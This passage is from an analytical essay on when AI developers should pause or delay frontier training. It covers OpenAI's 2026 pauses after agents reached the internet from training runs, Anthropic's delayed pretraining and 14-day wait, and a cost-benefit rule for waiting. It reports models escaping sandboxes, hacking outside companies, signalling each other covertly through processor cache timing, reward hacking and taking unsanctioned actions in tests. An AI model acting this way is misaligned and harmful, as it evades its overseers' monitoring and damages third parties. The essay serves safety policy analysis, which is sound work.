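OpenAI stopped the affected run and decided not to resume training that model, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. It then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. This wider pause must have begun between 20 September and 25 September, the day OpenAI published its report. OpenAI, quoted in The Tribune, said 11 days passed between the start of its pause and the restart on 1 October, but some of the work may have stopped for only six days.

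The incident happened on 20 September, according to OpenAI's report of 25 September and its statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). A syndicated report carried by NDTV gives the date as 2 September, which is a mistake, probably a dropped zero. The earlier date would make the pause 29 days long instead of 11.

| | Second pause, September 2026 |
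|---|---|
| What stopped | The affected run on 20 September; then other training, evaluation and inference with tools for the most capable models |
| What continued | Attacks on OpenAI's own environments by agents built on its most cyber-capable models; the halt did not extend to less capable models |
| What had to be true to resume | OpenAI had confirmed that the gap in its network controls was closed and had done more red-teaming |
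| Who decided | OpenAI |
| Stated cost | No total; an abandoned research model, and substantial compute reserved for continuous red-teaming, on top of the monitoring introduced in August |

### Eleven days of repairs

OpenAI quickly closed the gap by adding blocks at two independent layers and limiting address lookups to an approved list. Most of the remaining work was looking for other ways out, which OpenAI describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October.

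Teams of agents attacked isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the test was demanding because the agents had access to code and configuration details that a model in training would normally have to work out for itself. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found a way to signal each other by changing the data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

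OpenAI fixed software flaws and tightened its network. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its maintainers released new versions after OpenAI reported it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In response to the covert signals, OpenAI added checks to its monitors to spot models trying to collaborate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

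OpenAI concluded from the campaign only that its agents had found no easy way onto the internet that would also have escaped its monitoring. A difficult route, or an easy one that set off an alarm, could still exist. Complete isolation may not be practical because, as Diario TI notes, staff need some outside connections to operate and monitor the experiments. But if the safety of a run depends on alarms, it also depends on somebody stopping the run when one goes off, and that step had just failed. OpenAI says it improved its shutdown systems before resuming.

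OpenAI's stated condition for resuming training was also weak, because it promised more red-teaming without saying what result would allow training to restart. The company could have met that condition by doing the red-teaming, whatever it found. It seems to have done a good deal more, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified its fixes for the flaws they had found in its internal systems in a separate review.

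Training resumed without live internet access, and OpenAI says the restriction will stay until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget points out that the company didn't say what those improvements would be.

### How much the pauses held back

A leading developer can evidently stop its largest training run. OpenAI did so while preparing its most capable model for release, and was able to restart the run afterwards. If the hold began on 20 July, and if the same run was still going in September and stopped again, it was paused for up to 50 of the 73 days to 1 October. That makes it hard to argue that competition or the cost of idle chips rules out any stop at all, but it is much weaker evidence on whether OpenAI could stop for six months.

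Both pauses were partial. During the first, OpenAI continued work on customer products, smaller runs and other research. In September it generally paused work that used its most cyber-capable models with tools, but it apparently made a sensible exception for the agents testing its defences, which were still using those models this way.

It is unclear whether either pause covered pretraining. The summer pause covered RL. The September announcement is ambiguous, because "with tool-use" may describe all three activities in the sentence or only inference. When OpenAI announced the restart, it said it had resumed RL training and internal inference but did not mention pretraining. OpenAI may therefore have kept pretraining a successor during both pauses. That would have been less dangerous than continuing RL, but the pauses would then have done little to delay the next base model.

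For the most part, OpenAI stopped because something had already gone wrong. The company told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account, in which the first stop came immediately after the Hugging Face incident. The statement better describes the restrictions on Astra, which OpenAI imposed because of test results, before that model was known to have harmed anyone. Those restrictions are the best example in these months of a developer holding back work because of predicted danger.

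The first pause brought some improvement. In the summer, nearly eight weeks passed between an agent's first unintended access to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to the break-in. In September, an alarm came within twelve minutes, and the agent had only sent some questions to a chatbot. But OpenAI had said in August that it designed its controls so that one compromised service could not by itself open a way to the internet, and a month later one badly configured service did. OpenAI had set the conditions for restarting and judged that it met them, but by its own standard it restarted too early.

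Outsiders had little chance to point this out beforehand. OpenAI described the two-week pause only after it had ended, and published its account of the October restart 22 days after training resumed. It did announce on 18 August that its largest run was on hold, ten days before the run restarted. Critics then had time to ask what the company was waiting for, but they didn't have enough information to judge the answer.

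### The model sent back for more training

In the autumn OpenAI also called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the commentator thezvi described as pulled for insufficient alignment. Unlike the two pauses, this was a decision about release, and the problem lay mainly in the model's behaviour rather than its containment. It affected training because OpenAI hopes to do more RL on the same base model, which would keep the results of pretraining and redo part of the later training.

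On 1 September, OpenAI called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. Within weeks, it judged a later version not good enough to release. A reviewer who had approved further RL based on the first model's results would have been wrong about the second. OpenAI has since published a safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, so rejecting one version did not delay the series for long.

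## How have Anthropic, Google and Meta handled the choice?

OpenAI mostly stopped work that was already running after something had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic's biggest decision of the year came before pretraining began. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the delay was not caused by a safety or security incident, or by any "credible concern" that one had occurred, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

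### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November, so the planned start had probably already passed. Based on the months it named, the delay could be six weeks (from 30 November to 11 January, for example) or as long as thirteen (from 1 November to 31 January).

Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who had argued in August that pacing should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than waiting for a fixed period. Anthropic's delay fits that description because it can be extended, but the company itself decides when it is satisfied.

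The extra time is for protecting the technology from theft and making the models behave more reliably, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Anthropic already has restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments, which would protect its training methods as well as its weights. A thief with the methods would still have to train a model, but could do it with less compute.

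Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur reports that Amodei called this representative of what AI-driven searches were uncovering across the industry. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the flaws would have helped a thief. The company is also replacing outside software with its own, written with Claude's help. This should leave fewer suppliers for an attacker to compromise, but the security of the next model will then depend partly on code that an existing model helped write.

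Anthropic is improving its RL environments and pretraining data to make its models behave better. Its checks on major new algorithms include whether they would make a model harder to monitor.

Dozens of technical staff, mainly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams, had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, are now joining them. These transfers probably slow the next model more than moving product engineers would, because some of these people would otherwise be building it.

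Smaller research projects are continuing. According to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei writes in a footnote to his essay that this work will recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it. The delay could make the eventual model slightly more capable. If better algorithms multiply effective compute threefold a year, as in the earlier illustration, six weeks of normal progress would add about 13% to the effective compute of a run on the same chips. Anthropic has moved researchers to other work, so the real gain should be smaller.

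Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, had fallen below their offer price the week before the announcement. On the day of the announcement they rose 15.9%, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. One day's trading can have many causes, but the rise is some evidence against the view that a developer's share price will always fall if it delays training.

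The claim that no incident prompted the delay is plausible if taken narrowly, but Anthropic had other reasons to worry. METR's researchers thought that AI assistance explained much of the rough doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, and Anthropic had told regulators that it had met its own threshold for automated research. Its models had also broken into real computer systems during tests that year, and the faults it is now using the delay to fix include some of the kind those break-ins drew attention to.

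### Holding back models that already exist

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to IANS, the postponed models had not met the standards Anthropic thinks more capable systems need. Anthropic had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as recently as 9 November, so the release pause was either very new or did not cover them.

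Pausing releases does little to slow training. The developer loses revenue and some evidence from public use, but its staff can still use the unreleased model to write code and run experiments for the next one. Limiting internal use matters more for training. Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while testing continued, which should reduce how much that model can contribute to its successor.

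### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will try to make this kind of restriction routine. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research aimed at developing later ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Mathur adds that staff can use the model for security, alignment and safety work as soon as the company clears it for internal use.

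The wait only has an effect when Anthropic clears a model for internal use less than two weeks after training ends. Suppose training ends on 1 March and Anthropic clears the model on 8 March. Safety teams could start using it that day, but capability researchers would have to wait until 15 March. If the internal review took until 22 March, nobody could use the model before then, so the rule would make no difference.

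Even then, the effect is small at present. If a new generation arrives every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 8%, and older models could keep helping with research during the wait. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days as a general rule, which would lengthen the same cycle by up to a third (60 days) or a half (90 days). But a fixed wait slows a faster cycle proportionally more. If AI systems ever cut the time between generations to 30 days, a 14-day wait would add almost half. Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and he says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

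The exemption for safety work is sensible, since researchers need to study a new model to make it safer, but some work is hard to classify. For example, using a model to find graders that can be cheated is safety work, but repairing those graders would also improve the training of the next model. Anthropic would have to decide whether this was safety or capability research. It is also unclear whether staff could use a late checkpoint for capability research before training ended, since the 14 days begin only then.

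### What Anthropic paused in the summer

Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers, mentioned earlier, began in early April, around the time it said it would not release its Mythos model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying that the effort took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary. According to Axios, each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria.

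The incidents became public later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on 30 July the company reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It had found them by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. The models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards for the test, and they reached the internet because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's own tests, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

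Ten days later, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the report revealed a model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic called it Model 2 and had no plans at the time to release it. The company also said it was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported.

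Despite this, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. OpenAI announced its two-week pause four days later, and Axios presented the two companies as taking opposite positions. Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

This position is more consistent than it may look. Good containment can work even if nobody has measured a model's abilities exactly. The July incidents happened with the cyber safeguards switched off, so they don't show that those safeguards fail. But Anthropic was asking people to rely more on its safeguards just as it became less sure what the model could do.

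On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training. It had stopped RL in its higher-risk environments for several weeks, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Most RL had resumed by then, but some environments were still waiting for a review or for monitoring. The company had also briefly stopped its own cyber tests of unreleased models and suspended outsiders' tests. Gizmodo noted that Anthropic gave no date for resuming the outside tests.

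If "several weeks" means at least three, the RL pause began by about 10 August, so Anthropic was probably already holding back some RL when it said on 14 August that a pause on its most capable models would not be required. Both statements can be true, because pausing some environments is different from pausing a whole model. But readers in mid-August could easily have concluded that Anthropic was not holding anything back. An analyst quoted by Axios said that Anthropic would most likely be the first to reach artificial general intelligence if it did not commit to an internal pause.

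The pause itself was sensible. Each RL environment has its own tasks and grader, so a developer can switch off one that is badly isolated or rewards cheating while the rest of the run continues. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

More worryingly, Anthropic admits in the same assessment that its checks before release had not shown that its models had misalignment of this severity. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, in which a model must either give up or break the rules. The company says the most concerning behaviour is still hard to find before release, and that monitoring and preventing reward hacking in RL get harder as models improve. Its confidence in mid-August therefore looks somewhat premature.

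During the summer Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic and built a tool that scans a model's actions as it works. Fortune (2026) reports that the tool blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. This is better than relying on someone to act on an alarm, the step that failed at OpenAI on 20 September. But ending one task doesn't stop the other copies of the model, so staff would still have to decide whether to halt the whole run.

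### What is known about Google and Meta

Google and Meta had similar accidents in testing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports Google's disclosure on 18 September that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies in May during a test of its cyber capabilities. In one case the model guessed passwords, and in the other two it found login details in a public code repository. Google disclosed the attacks after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Meta's Muse AI broke into another company's systems after a misconfigured test, run by the security firm Irregular, gave it internet access.

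It is unclear whether either company then delayed a pretraining run or paused any RL. The decisions they have described concern releases. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. That delay need not have slowed training, because Meta's researchers could have spent the extra time doing more RL on the same model or pretraining the next one.

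Google launched Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November, about two weeks before Anthropic announced its delay. The launch does not show whether Google had waited before training that model or was waiting to train another. The 2025 versions of Google's and Meta's safety policies don't settle whether either company held off training, because Google's had no fixed trigger for a hold and Meta's had only a narrow one.

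The picture is no clearer for xAI or the Chinese developers. None of them appears in KTVU's list of incidents, and it is not known whether any has held back a run for safety. A company can postpone training without telling anyone, so its silence doesn't prove that it went ahead. Axios reported in August that all the frontier companies had signed a letter about "pacing the frontier", but public support for slowing down doesn't show what a company did with its next run.

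### Delaying pretraining compared with pausing RL

Anthropic has used both kinds of hold, which protect against different things. While a developer delays pretraining, the new model has no weights to steal, and engineers can still change its data and algorithms. But existing models remain in use, so delaying the next model would not have prevented Anthropic's summer incidents, which involved models that had already been trained.

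Pausing RL stops a model from acting in the training environment and from being rewarded for bad behaviour, so it is the better response when a monitor has just caught a model trying to escape. The developer still has to guard the partly trained weights during the pause, and pausing doesn't fix mistakes made in pretraining.

| | Delay before pretraining | Pause in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly protects against | Theft of the new weights; faults in data or algorithms; a stronger model arriving before its safeguards | Harmful actions during training; rewards for cheating |
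| Does not address | Existing models and their internal use | Theft of existing weights; faults from pretraining |
| Main cost | Every later stage starts later | Interrupted work, and less practice at the paused tasks |
| How the hold ends | The developer starts the run | Workloads or environments restart as each one passes |
| If going ahead proves a mistake | The developer may have to repeat months of pretraining | The developer can return to an earlier checkpoint |

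A six-week delay before pretraining pushes the rest of the schedule back by about six weeks, unless the developer shortens a later stage. The developer can plan for the delay and give the chips other work. A pause in RL comes with less warning, though a checkpoint preserves what the model has learned. An RL pause can also be much narrower. If the developer switched off 60 of a run's 400 environments, training could continue on the other 340 with little or no delay, but the model would miss the practice that the 60 provided. If those were the higher-risk environments, the model might end up weaker at the skills that made them risky, such as hacking or working for long periods with tools.

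Developers can end either hold whenever they choose, but an RL pause tends to end in stages. OpenAI restarted its paused Astra workloads as it moved each one to more secure systems, and Anthropic resumed most of its RL while some environments stayed off. Restarting in stages lets safe work, including safety research, resume quickly, but it also makes it harder to tell when a pause has ended or how much of the training it covered.

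Mistakes from starting too soon are easier to undo in RL than in pretraining. If a developer finds a bad grader, it can return to a checkpoint from before the model trained on it. If it discovers after four months of pretraining that the data taught the model something dangerous, later training may hide the problem without removing it, and fixing it properly could mean repeating much of those four months. That is a good reason to settle questions about data and algorithms before pretraining, even if the risk of a break-out is low at that stage. Rolling back either kind of training cannot undo a theft or an attack on another company.

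A developer deciding whether to end an RL pause has better evidence than Anthropic will have in January. It can run the model through a small number of attempts in the repaired environment and see whether it still cheats or escapes. Anthropic will not be able to test its next model this way. It can check whether its clusters are secure and whether its monitors work on current models, but it will have to judge the new data and algorithms from small trial models.

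Anthropic's announcement also applied only to pretraining. Under its reported terms, the company could spend the delay doing more RL on models it has already pretrained, and could have a considerably more capable agent by January without having started the next base model.

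## When is waiting worth its cost?

By postponing pretraining, Anthropic gave up at least six weeks in exchange for better security and better training data. Whether that was a good trade depends on what would probably have gone wrong if the company had started in November. Leaving rivals aside, a developer should wait when

p × (k + q × h) > cost of delay

Here p is the chance that the unfinished review will find a serious fault that also affects the new run, and k is the extra cost of fixing that fault late instead of before the run. The chance that the fault causes harm in the meantime is q, and the size of that harm is h. The left side is the developer's expected loss from starting without the review's results. Most arguments for waiting are reasons to think that k, q or h is large, while most arguments for proceeding are reasons to think that delay is expensive or that waiting wouldn't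 reveal the fault.

### What an early start puts at risk

Harm during training is the best-documented risk, at least for RL. OpenAI's agents reached the internet from training runs in May and September 2026. Existing models have behaved similarly in tests. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

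A large run also gives rare failures many more chances to happen. Suppose one attempt in a million ends with the model doing damage outside its sandbox. A test of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly miss the problem, but a run of ten million attempts would produce about ten cases. That is a good reason to delay a large RL run while its containment is in doubt, but not to delay pretraining.

Model weights can be stolen as soon as training begins to produce them, and nobody can reverse the theft. A developer that is two months away from finishing a security upgrade can avoid some of this risk by delaying training. But a checkpoint from the first weeks of a four-month run is far less useful to a thief than the finished model, so the developer could also start on time and require the upgrade to be finished by the halfway point. That works if engineers can improve security around a running job.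 If the job would have to move to a new cluster, it is simpler to wait and start it there.

The extra cost of a late fix, k, depends on the fault. A flaw in the pretraining data could mean repeating months of training, but a badly tuned monitor takes about as long to fix late as early, so its k is close to zero. OpenAI abandoned a research model after the September incident but gave no figure for the loss, and there is little other public evidence on k. A developer can still consider which faults its unfinished review is likely to find, and if most are in the monitors, late repair costs are no reason to postpone pretraining.

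Developers also face more pressure to use a model once they have trained it. Suppose a model would earn 100, cost 60 to train and do an expected 50 of harm (all invented figures). Before training, the developer should decide against it, because 100 − 60 − 50 is −10. After training, the 60 is already spent, so using the model appears to be worth 100 − 50, or 50, even though it is just as dangerous as before. If the unfinished safety review would reveal the expected harm, the developer has a strong reason to finish it before paying for training.

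The pressure applies to internal use as well as sales. If SemiAnalysis was right that Anthropic kept Claude 3.5 Opus in-house to improve a smaller model, Anthropic had a clear commercial reason. Understanding AI notes that Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so a developer that can transfer most of a large model's skill to a small one has a strong incentive to do so.

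Developers can resist this pressure. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic delayed the release of its first Claude model by about six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. He has since called the delay "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. But Anthropic had no customers to disappoint then, because Claude was its first product, and it now has many, as well as public shareholders.

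### Whether safety researchers need the stronger model

The most serious argument for proceeding is that people learn how to make powerful models safe by working with them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), describes the aim of using each generation of AI to make the next one safer and easier to control. A stronger model would let researchers study problems that weaker models don't have, and it would do some of the research itself.

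*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing from learning by waiting. Scaling up a technology reveals things about it that waiting might not, but a developer that scales up something dangerous may be unable to undo the damage. Waiting can reveal side effects that are invisible at first. In the paper's economic model, holding back now is valuable partly because it preserves the option of stopping later if bad news arrives.

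One proof shows that the best policy in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can scale in each period and adjusts the cap as new information comes in. This is similar to a gate. The proof is general, but the model is very simple. Scale is a single number and the technology is either good or bad, so the result supports a moving cap but doesn't show how large the next step of a real training run should be.

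In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) quantifies when to stop and learn, using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In this scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost every mental task in 18 months. If the developer never slows down, humans have a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of AI. These assumptions are one group's judgements, so Gan's results show what follows from them and are not forecasts.

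In the simplest version of the model, the value of a month's pause is

m × A − w

m measures how much a month of safety research reduces all later danger, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of keeping the present model in use for another month. At the start of the scenario, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. A total danger of H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so 1.386 is the 75% chance, and the first month of pausing lowers it to about 72%. The value of a month then falls as the models grow more dangerous and less of the danger lies ahead. It turns negative just before month 16.

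This version assumes that safety research is equally productive at every stage. Gan also tests the case in which stronger models make it three times as productive by the end, and an immediate 12-month pause is still the best choice. Continuing first is clearly better only if half of what researchers learn early on also becomes useless for later models. The best time to pause then moves to about month nine, and the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

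Even on assumptions chosen to favour studying a stronger model first, almost all the benefit comes from pausing at some point, and little from choosing the ideal month. The events of 2026 also weaken the claim that safety teams had run out of things to study. OpenAI's network gap, its missed alerts and Anthropic's badly isolated RL environments were all problems with existing systems, and researchers could work on them without training a larger model. The case for training the next model first is stronger when a team has dealt with such problems and can state what it expects to learn from that model that it couldn't learn from existing ones.

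### Idle chips, reassigned staff and delayed benefits

The compute cost of a delay is the value of using the chips for the training run minus the value of their next best use. That difference may be much less than the cluster's full bill. Suppose a cluster costs $5 million a day, or $210 million over six weeks. If serving customers and running smaller experiments recovered 70% of that value, the delay would waste the remaining $63 million.

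Anthropic's financial filing suggests that the company could find other uses for chips left idle by a pause. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes the filing's description of the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Demand has historically exceeded capacity, so Anthropic should be able to put spare chips to use soon. However, Anthropic also warns in the filing that it could end up holding leased or dedicated infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs. Chips in a cluster designed for one enormous training job may be hard to rent out in small pieces, and a six-week gap may be too short to convert them.

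Staff can also switch to other work, as Anthropic's pretraining researchers did when they moved to safeguards and security. They will probably be less productive there than in their own specialty, at least at first, but someone who has built training systems knows those systems' weak points. Researchers on smaller projects need not move if that work continues during the delay, as at Anthropic.

A delay also postpones the next model's benefits to people outside the company. Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the best way to speed up the search for treatments. If a model that helps find a cure arrives six weeks late, some patients will die who would otherwise have lived. Nobody can identify these patients, or the people who would be harmed by a model whose developer started training too soon, but the harm to both groups is real.

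*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes the argument about benefits furthest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long warned about AI risk, but here he compares developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will die of something if medicine doesn't improve. On that view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

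Anyone who also gives weight to future generations will accept much less risk, because those generations would lose everything in a catastrophe and very little from a delay. For many settings of his models, Bostrom recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). This works best if most of the danger comes with deployment. In 2026 some of it came during training and testing, so a developer that hurried to the finished model would already have taken part of the risk that the pause was meant to reduce.

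Advanced AI might also protect people from other disasters. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) points out that delaying it could leave the world exposed for longer to dangers such as engineered diseases. Delay still reduces the total risk if AI is more dangerous than all the other threats together. The longer exposure matters for a pause lasting decades, but a six-week pause hardly changes the risk from other threats.

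How much customers lose by waiting depends heavily on the period measured. Under the policy Gan works out for the 18-month scenario, the developer does only safety research for seven and a half months and then resumes development. Customers lose about half the value of AI services over two years, but only 4.1% over five years. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. A company that needs to raise money next year will look at the two-year figure, though the five-year one seems a better guide to what society gives up.

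### Compute saved up during a pause

While a developer waits, chips keep improving and data centres keep growing, so the compute it could use for training can grow much larger than the amount it does use. This gap is called a compute overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it by how quickly leading laboratories could raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to. The fear is that a paused developer will eventually restart with a huge training run and skip the intermediate models that would have given warning of trouble.

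A six-week delay doesn't create a serious overhang, but a five-year ban could. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the stock grows by about 10% in six weeks, about 50% in six months and roughly 50-fold in five years. If better algorithms add another 13% in six weeks, as in the earlier illustration, effective compute rises by about 24% over that period, far less than the twofold increase at which OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests.

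Longer pauses have few good precedents. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found it uncommon for a technology to stall and then jump back to its old trend. Land speed records partially did, but the jump didn't last. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog gives a good reason why AI might differ. Most stalled technologies lacked research into the technology itself, whereas AI may mainly lack compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone trains a frontier model. Another commenter, on *Against argument from overhang risk*, imagines a three-year pause with three new generations of chips. If each were four times better than the last, the same money would buy 64 times as much compute.

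Cheaper compute makes a jump possible after a pause, but the developer still has to choose to make it. *Cruxes for overhang* puts a laboratory's response somewhere between resuming at its old rate and catching up to where it would have been. Since this developer is free to ignore its rivals, it could restart with a run of the size it had planned before the pause and keep testing at fixed steps. The overhang argument is therefore mostly a reason to decide, before pausing, how to restart.

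The essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* notes that the overhang argument depends on assuming that the developer would make up all the lost ground in one step, and would have learned something from the intermediate models that also applied to the dangerous ones. Even if researchers would have learned a lot from the intermediate models, the pause may still have provided useful time.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start of the scenario lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points even if nobody learns anything during it. The developer has more compute when it resumes, so it passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster and spends less time with each dangerous model. The same pause would raise the chance of catastrophe if it began after about month 13, because the developer would be waiting with a more dangerous model in use.

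This result depends on the assumption that moving from one level of capability to the next is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster steps are more dangerous, for example because staff have less time to test, the early pause could increase the risk. Nobody has measured how speed affects the danger, so for long pauses it is unclear whether an overhang makes things better or worse on balance.

### Working the rule with numbers

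A developer usually has more options than starting or waiting. In an example with invented figures, suppose k is 20 and q × h is 50, for instance because a fault has a 5% chance of causing harm of 1,000. Finding a serious fault too late then costs 70 on average. Delaying the whole run until the review ends costs 6 and catches every such fault. Gating the run, which means starting with a small share of the compute and testing before releasing the next share, costs 1 and catches 60% of these faults in time.

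Relative to starting at full size with no check, the full delay has a net value of 70p − 6, and the gate has a net value of 0.6 × 70p − 1, or 42p − 1.

| Chance of a serious fault (p) | Full delay | Gate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.5 | 1.1 | Gate |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 3.2 | Gate |
| 0.20 | 8.0 | 7.4 | Full delay |

The gate is better than no check when p exceeds about 2.4%, and the full delay is better than no check when p exceeds about 8.6%. At p = 10%, the delay is therefore better than no check, but the gate is better still. The delay catches the 40% of faults that the gate misses, at an extra cost of 5, so it is better than the gate only when 28p exceeds 5, or when p is above about 18%.

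Decision theorists call 70p the value of perfect information, which is the most a developer should give up for a review that catches everything. When p = 0.10, it is 7. The review has this value only if its results could change the decision, so it is worth nothing for this purpose if the developer would start on the planned date whatever the reviewers found.

The answer depends heavily on the share of faults the gate catches. The full delay would be the better choice from about p = 0.10 if the gate caught 30% of faults, but only from p = 0.71 if it caught 90%. That share is probably high for faults in the training set-up, which small runs expose well, and lower for abilities that appear only in the finished model.

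A gate can also stop a sound run. If p is 0.10 and the gate halts one in ten sound runs, losing 5 each time, false alarms reduce the gate's value by 0.45 on average, from 3.2 to 2.75. The gate is still the best choice here. But a developer that adds many gates, each with its own false alarms, could eventually lose more to them than to one proper delay.

### What the numbers hide

A developer can learn something about p and k from its own history. If three of its last twelve reviews found a serious fault, 25% is a reasonable first guess for the next one, though a new model may fail in new ways. The developer has no such record for rare disasters, and informed people disagree widely about them. Gan contrasts three estimates: the AI Futures Project's 75%, a forecasting team's 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. These cover different events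 and periods, so they aren't directly comparable, but they lead to very different values for q × h.

If q × h in the example is raised from 50 to 500, the full delay becomes better than the gate at about p = 0.024, instead of 0.18. If it is lowered to 5, the delay isn't worthwhile at all until p reaches 0.24. Two careful people who agree about everything except the worst outcomes can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same run. The rule won't settle that disagreement, but it makes the source clear, because each person has to state their judgement about catastrophe separately from their claims about the schedule.

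The rule also adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. Hugging Face, for instance, had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Suppose that only 10 of the 50 in expected harm falls on the developer, through lawsuits, lost customers and cleanup costs. The developer then loses 30 from a fault instead of 70. For the developer, the full delay becomes worthwhile only when p reaches 0.20, and better than the gate only when p reaches 0.42. When p is between 0.18 and 0.42, a developer that counts only its own losses would choose the gate, although the delay would be better for everyone taken together.

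Koh and Sanguanmoo include this problem in their model, where the firm may not bear the full harm to society or may gain more than its share of the benefits. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and found that selfish actors should accept even more risk. A developer can also be biased toward waiting too long, because it doesn't receive all the benefits of its next model and may not count the patients who would have been treated sooner. When the delay is short and the risk is severe, the harm to outsiders that a developer ignores seems likely to exceed the benefits it ignores.

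Finally, the example assumes that the developer uses the delay to find faults and can repair them. If the developer found only half of them, the delay's value would fall to 35p − 6, which is negative when p is below 0.17. At p = 0.20 the delay would be worth 1, against 7.4 for the gate. If staff learned and repaired nothing, the delay would lose 6. Gan's formula for a month's pause also gives a loss when m is zero, because it then counts only the danger of keeping the present model in use for longer.

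Before delaying a run, a developer should write down the questions it wants answered and the repairs it wants finished. Anthropic could name several in November, including securing its clusters and improving its pretraining data before the run used it. A developer with no such list would usually do better to start the run with gated compute.

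## Does holding back help if rivals carry on?

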